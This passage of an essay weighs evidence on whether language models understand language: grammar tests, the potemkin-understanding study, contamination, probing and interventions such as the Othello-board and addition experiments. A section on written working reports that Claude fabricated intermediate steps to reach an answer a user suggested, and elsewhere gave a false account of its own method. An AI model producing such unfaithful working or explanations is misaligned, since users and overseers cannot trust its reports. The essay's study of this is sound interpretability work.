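The answer key is also open to question. The model rejected all 11 sentences that the researchers considered ungrammatical, but also three of the five they considered grammatical. One was "John likes Mary's picture of himself". Many English speakers accept this, but under the usual textbook rule, which goes back to Chomsky, "himself" can't skip over "Mary" to refer to John. Another was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize. When the researchers asked for a sentence that breaks a rule,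 the model offered "Who did who see?" They marked this wrong because people do say it, though linguists often give questions like it as examples of rule-breaking. In at least two of these cases, the model seems to have relied on textbook rules rather than actual usage.

### Analysing a sentence

Other linguists have found reasoning models much better at this sort of work. Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes gave 120 complex sentences to several versions of ChatGPT and to Meta's Llama 3.1. As Pohl reports for the University of California, they asked each model to analyse the sentence, say whether it had a particular linguistic property, and draw a diagram of it. For a simple case, the diagram might group the words like this:

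 [is tired]]

The brackets show that "the man who will drive" is one unit and that "is" belongs to the main clause. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models can "reflect on how language is organized" as well as use it. Nadis (2025), in *For the First Time, AI Analyzes Language as Well as a Human Expert*, contrasts this conclusion with the claim in the *New York Times* essay that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".

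The two groups of linguists disagree about centre-embedding in particular. Murphy and colleagues quote Beguš's team as saying that o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, built centre-embedded sentences without being specifically asked to, and that this suggests it had acquired grammatical structure. Murphy's team found that the newer o3-mini-high could not detect that such a sentence was missing a verb. Both findings could be correct, because building a sentence of your own choosing is a different task from spotting a fault in someone else's. The models were also different, and o3-mini is a smaller version of its family.

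Being able to draw the diagram is good evidence that models can analyse language, but weaker evidence that they understand it. A scholar might diagram a sentence in a language she can barely read, as long as she knows which words are verbs and which endings go with them. A model has probably trained on a great many linguistics textbooks and could have learned diagramming from them.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

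A model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme correctly, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, false fronts put up to look like prosperous settlements.

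Mancoridis and colleagues start with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the middle line should have 7, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake. They formalize this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that classifies every possible example as fitting the concept or not, with f* as the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if every human interpretation that matches f* on S matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on all of S but differs from it somewhere else.

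Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to use the concept. In separate tests, they checked whether models' answers were consistent with their earlier ones.

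The published rates are easy to misread, because the researchers doubled some of them so that 1 would mean "no better than guessing". The table shows both:

| Task | Published rate | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that fits | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or doesn't | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognise its own example as fitting or not | 0.22 | 11% |
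| Agree with its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

A 28% failure rate is still high for a system that has just given the right definition. In the test of recognising their own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. Incoherence therefore seems to vary widely between language models.

The study's biggest gap is that it didn't measure how people would do. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and they print examples that support this claim. But teachers often meet students who can recite a definition and then misapply it. Some of the material was also hard. For the psychological biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the experts' judgments were treated as the correct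 answers.

The researchers anticipated the complaint that one definition is too little evidence. They also separately analyzed cases where the model had given a correct definition and then classified several examples correctly. In these cases, models did only modestly better on the next ten examples. This answers the complaint well, but the analysis doesn't include a comparison with people, who might also have improved only modestly.

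Their conclusion is a little stronger than their proof. They show that an exam for people is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. They then write as if it were valid only in that case. But the exam would also be valid for a model that made fewer kinds of mistake than people, or one that made strange mistakes the exam happened to catch. They do establish that somebody has to check whether the exam is valid for a model. A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept because we know a lot about how people go wrong, but we know much less about how models do.

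### Choosing questions that can tell the difference

In the "glarts" test, Murphy and colleagues replaced a real word with an invented one and also made the sentence ungrammatical. Because they made both changes at once, the result can't separate the effect of one from the other. Testing all four combinations, with a real or invented word in a grammatical or ungrammatical sentence, could have done so.

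| If the model… | "Dogs", 5 words | "Dogs", 6 words | "Glarts", 5 words | "Glarts", 6 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| knows the rule | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| remembers only the famous sentence | accepts | guesses | guesses | guesses |
| accepts anything of this kind | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| **o3-mini-high's answers** | accepted | not asked | not asked | accepted |

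The model's two answers rule out the first explanation, at least as a complete account, but not the other two. The missing answers would help to tell those two apart. So would a seven-word version, "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs dogs dog", which is grammatical again. A model that rejected the six-word sentence only because it was too long would reject this one too.

A lopsided list of questions causes a similar problem. Of the 16 sentences, 11 were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 69% without reading any of them. Hu and Levy avoid this by averaging the score on good sentences with the score on bad ones. By that measure, rejecting everything scores 50%. The o3-mini-high model, which judged all 11 bad sentences and 2 of the 5 good ones correctly, scores 70%.

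Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, developed a systematic way to find revealing questions. They took nine models, from simple word-counters to GPT-2, and used a computer to find hundreds of sentence pairs where two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely. Then they asked people the same question. At least one model had to be wrong about each pair, so every answer helped to choose between them. GPT-2's judgments came closest to people's, but the pairs also revealed clear failures that ordinary sentences would probably not have revealed.

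Adding more questions of the same kind does much less. Twenty minimal pairs that block different shortcuts test understanding better than a thousand that one shortcut can solve. Someone who guessed at 20 pairs would get them all right about once in a million attempts, but a program with a shortcut that worked for one pair might get all 20 right every time. BERT did almost as well as people on a whole benchmark of arguments because words such as "not" gave the answers away.

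### When the model has seen the test

The questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a correct answer could come from memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the web, especially when the company doesn't publish the data.

To avoid testing models on their training data, Hu and Levy collected 222 items from news articles published between 20 and 26 March 2023, after that data ended. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training. Both precautions are temporary, because later models can train on those articles and poems, and on the papers that discuss them.

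Contamination can also make a model look worse than it is. An old riddle asks where to bury the survivors of a plane that crashes on a border. The answer is that nobody buries survivors, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 both got versions of it wrong. A newer model that has read the riddle many times may get it right from memory. But if a tester asks where to bury the victims, the model might still answer that nobody buries survivors. The question's familiarity would have caused the mistake, and the model might have answered an unfamiliar question correctly.

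If a 2026 model passed the old questions word for word, that would not show much. Dentella and colleagues put all 40 of their questions online with the answers, and Murphy and colleagues printed their prompts and explained what the right response would have been. If a new model rejects the sixth "glarts", it may have worked out the grammar, or the paper may have been in its training data. The tester can find out more by inventing another word.

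## Can looking inside a model settle what its output cannot?

Looking inside a model can show how it produced an answer, at least in simple cases. People still have to decide whether producing answers that way counts as understanding.

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a tiny language, which *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes as having ten names and ten predicates that make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned all 100 sentences separately, as a tourist learns phrases. Both would say the same things, so those sentences wouldn't show which speaker knew the rule. Evans suggested teaching them a new name. After hearing "Zoe runs", the first speaker should also understand "Zoe sings", but the second should not. Another way to tell them apart is to examine their internal states.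 Linguists who study people mostly have to rely on tests like Evans's, but with a language model they can also look inside.

### Reading the activity, then changing it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These change with every word, whereas the numbers set during training stay the same. Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations carry some piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They record the activations for many sentences of both kinds, then train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. The simplest probe calculates:

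score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b to get a score. A positive score means "plural" and a negative one means "singular". If the probe is right about new sentences, the activations contain information about grammatical number.

A model may not use all the information that researchers can read from its activations. An inspector aboard a submarine might work out its speed from the ripples in a cup of tea, but steadying the cup would not slow the submarine. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

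A probe alone can make a model look more capable than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a probe could read the last digit of a sum from a model's activations, but the model's accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in its training data.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, took both steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found activity associated with Texas on the way to the answer, which suggests that the model was not simply recalling it. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".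 This specific change is much better evidence than just any wrong answer would be, because disturbing almost anything inside a model could spoil its answer. They also found a shortcut that led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, and the model used both routes at once.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 neither by recalling a memorised answer nor by using the method children learn at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives these as two natural guesses about how a program trained on text might do the sum.

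Claude ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer Claude gave. It had memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do, but not the whole sum.

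The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers checked the model's internal activity as it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same two calculations as before.

The correct answer could have come from a memorised table, the school method or many other procedures. Anyone who also read Claude's explanation would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it used the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add by a separate process that gave it no insight into how it adds.

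The false explanation is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's description of its own workings as evidence about them. It isn't evidence that Claude doesn't understand addition, because an adult who simply sees that the answer is 95 might also recite the school method if asked.

Claude also used its knowledge of 6 plus 9 in a task that didn't ask for a sum. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. A stored reply to the question "What is 36 + 59?" would not have helped with this task. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with the activity for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

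These are some of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then they see only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They trace the steps in a simplified copy of the model, and this tracing does not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to use. Anthropic says following the steps takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words.

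Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by turning these points, much as one adds hours on a clock. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) still describes the mechanism as debated. Interventions may not end the debate either. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, warns that its methods cannot identify a single procedure as the one a model uses, and that the same model may contain both rules of thumb and exact calculation.

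### When the model writes down its working

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, but many newer models write out their working first. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted the statements in 202 pieces of written working on four- and six-digit sums. In 195 of the statements, the model added a carry from an earlier column, as in "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". A model can use what it has already written, so it might really follow the school method in its written working even if it doesn't use that method internally. To find out, researchers would have to alter a written carry and see whether the answer changed.

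A model's written working can be genuine for one problem and invented for another. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude did calculate the square root of 64 when its working said so. They also asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. Claude, which can't work out that cosine in its head, worked backwards from 4 and wrote down 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Claude's working led to that answer instead.

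### Do questions and relative clauses share a mechanism?

In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows "liked" because "who" is already its object. "I know that the man liked" is incomplete without an object such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Fillers and gaps also occur in relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and in sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Many linguists, including Chomsky, have argued that these constructions share an underlying structure. A model could get them all right by learning that structure or by learning a separate rule for each construction, and its sentences might look the same either way.

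To find out which, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven of these constructions in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They ran the model on a sentence with a gap, called the source, and a matching sentence without one, called the base. They then changed the activations for the base:

new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

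Here b and s are the lists of activations for the base and the source, and a is a direction that a training procedure finds without changing the model. The formula replaces the base's value along that direction with the source's and leaves the rest of the base unchanged. For example, if b is (2, 5), s is (7, 1) and a is (1, 0), the new b is (7, 5).

If a captures the difference between sentences with and without a gap, the model should now predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked", as it would if the sentence had contained "who". The important test was whether a direction found with one construction also worked on another. For example, a direction found with questions might make the model predict a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked".

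It often did. The researchers used 400 test sentences for each construction and compared the results with two controls. One was the choice between "is" and "are", which also depends on an earlier word but involves no gap. The other compared verbs such as "ran" and "liked", to check that the direction did not just make the model expect a full stop. In sentences with one clause, the gap constructions affected one another significantly more than they affected either control, at every position from the filler to the verb. The main results are for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and two larger models behaved similarly.

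The sharing was uneven, however. Relative clauses were among the more isolated constructions, even though they were the most common. The effect was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things, a distinction that plays little part in the usual linguistic account. Directions found in one-clause sentences also did not transfer strongly to two-clause sentences. Pythia therefore seems to have something between one general rule and seven separate tricks. Boguraev and colleagues point out that people's grammar may be just as untidy, and that nobody has settled how uniform a mechanism must be to count as a rule. They used only English sentences generated from templates.

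This experiment could show whether the same part of the model's activity is responsible for handling both questions and relative clauses correctly, whereas a minimal pair can show only that the model handles both correctly.

### The crow and the Othello board

Researchers have also looked for a model's representation of a situation, rather than its knowledge of grammar. The best-known experiments used Othello, a game played on 64 squares in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type model only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. It did so even when the researchers excluded from its training every game that began with a certain opening,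 about a quarter of all possible games.

Li compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their moves. The crow starts to call out legal moves of its own. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on their board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement.

Li's team trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes did badly, but more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. This left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might be computing the board from traces of the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained simple probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were almost perfectly accurate. The model has to produce moves for both players, so it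 makes sense for it to keep track of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

Both teams also edited the model's activations to change a disc in its representation of the board. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using that representation to choose moves, not just carrying information about the board.

Nanda's team later found that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were good enough by then. In 2024 other researchers found many narrow rules inside the model, including one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model tracked how late in the game it was and made the moves common at that stage more likely. The experiments in which changing the board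 changed the moves still stand, but these findings suggest that the model assembles its board from many special cases.

The experiments count against the view that a program trained only on symbols can learn only which symbols follow which, because the model also learned something about the board the symbols described. But an Othello board has 64 squares, each in one of three states, and every move is public. The world people talk about has no such limits, so a model that can keep track of a board might not keep track of much else.

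### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to propose three grades of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism:

| Grade | What the model needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | One internal pattern for many descriptions of the same thing | A pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Links between concepts that match the facts, and in some cases change with them | The Othello board |
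| Principled | A compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases | Clock arithmetic in a small network |

The Golden Gate Bridge pattern became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers at Anthropic forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

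The third grade is the clearest contrast with Block's table of stored replies. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 goes once round the clock with 13 left over. At first the network memorised the sums in its training and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it gave every possible answer c a score, which was the sum over five values of k of:

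cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score at every k. A wrong answer may score well at one k but scores badly at others. The network had switched from looking up answers in a table to computing them with something like a formula.

Large models seldom rely on one mechanism of this kind. Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix", in which memorised passages, rules of thumb and general procedures all contribute to the same answer. Some models have a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument correctly, but associations with the argument's content can override it. Such a model is more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions. This mixture might also explain how GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme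 and then fail to follow it, though nobody has traced what happened inside the model in that case.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models understand in general. This is a better question, but it also means that finding a good mechanism is not enough, because the model may use a worse one for its next answer.

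### A pocket calculator carries the 1

Having a mechanism like ours isn't sufficient for understanding. A pocket calculator carries digits when it adds, as people learn to do at school and Claude does not, but hardly anyone thinks the calculator understands arithmetic. Block's Martians suggest that a mechanism like ours isn't necessary either. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model may understand in an alien way, although they think people deserve more trust because people can override their rules of thumb and look for a few principles that explain many facts.

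A defender of the three grades could reply that the calculator can only add, whereas Claude used the same knowledge to date a journal. This is a good reason to rank Claude above the calculator, but it won't persuade Searle that Claude understands language. The man in the Chinese room could keep a perfect Othello board in his notes, and changing the notes would change his moves. On Searle's view, he would still be handling symbols that mean nothing to him. Experiments on activations can't refute this view, because they can only reveal more steps in a program.

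Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding means grasping connections, a view many philosophers support. But someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, or having felt sensations such as a tickle, can accept every experiment and still reject their grades of understanding. When two people know exactly how a model reached an answer and still disagree about whether it understood, their dispute is very like one over whether a submarine swims. Chomsky's claim that these are questions of decision, not fact, is much more plausible in that case than it was for a jury reading a transcript.

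People might still have reasons for how they decide to use "understands". If they use it to predict how a machine will cope with new cases, they should care more about the clock procedure than about a memorised table, since only the procedure works for sums the network has never seen. Researchers can discover which of the two a network has, but people still have to decide whether to call it understanding.

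### Does this explain the model or the language?

These experiments partly meet Chomsky's demand for explanation, though only for the model. Changing a model's activity is more like making his bees fly to an island than like filming them, because it lets researchers say what would have happened under different conditions, such as what the model would have answered if Texas had been California. So far the work has explained particular answers and a few abilities, but it has not come close to explaining how a large model produces English.

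A mechanism found inside a model may not explain human language. A rule in Pythia's activations would not show that children have the same rule, just as Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 does not show that people add that way. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies how models learn filler-gap sentences under "developmental constraints", which is closer to the child's situation.

Boguraev and colleagues claim more modestly that studying models can give linguists new ideas to test. Ethics forbids altering a child's brain to see which sentences go wrong, but researchers could alter Pythia's processing thousands of times. They found that the difference between people and things affected how the model handled sentences, an effect linguists had largely overlooked. Psychologists already know that hearing one sentence makes another with the same structure easier to produce, and that shared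 words strengthen the effect. They could test whether a question about a person helps more with a later sentence about a person than with one about a thing. If it does, the evidence about human language will come from that experiment on people, although the idea for it came from studying Pythia.
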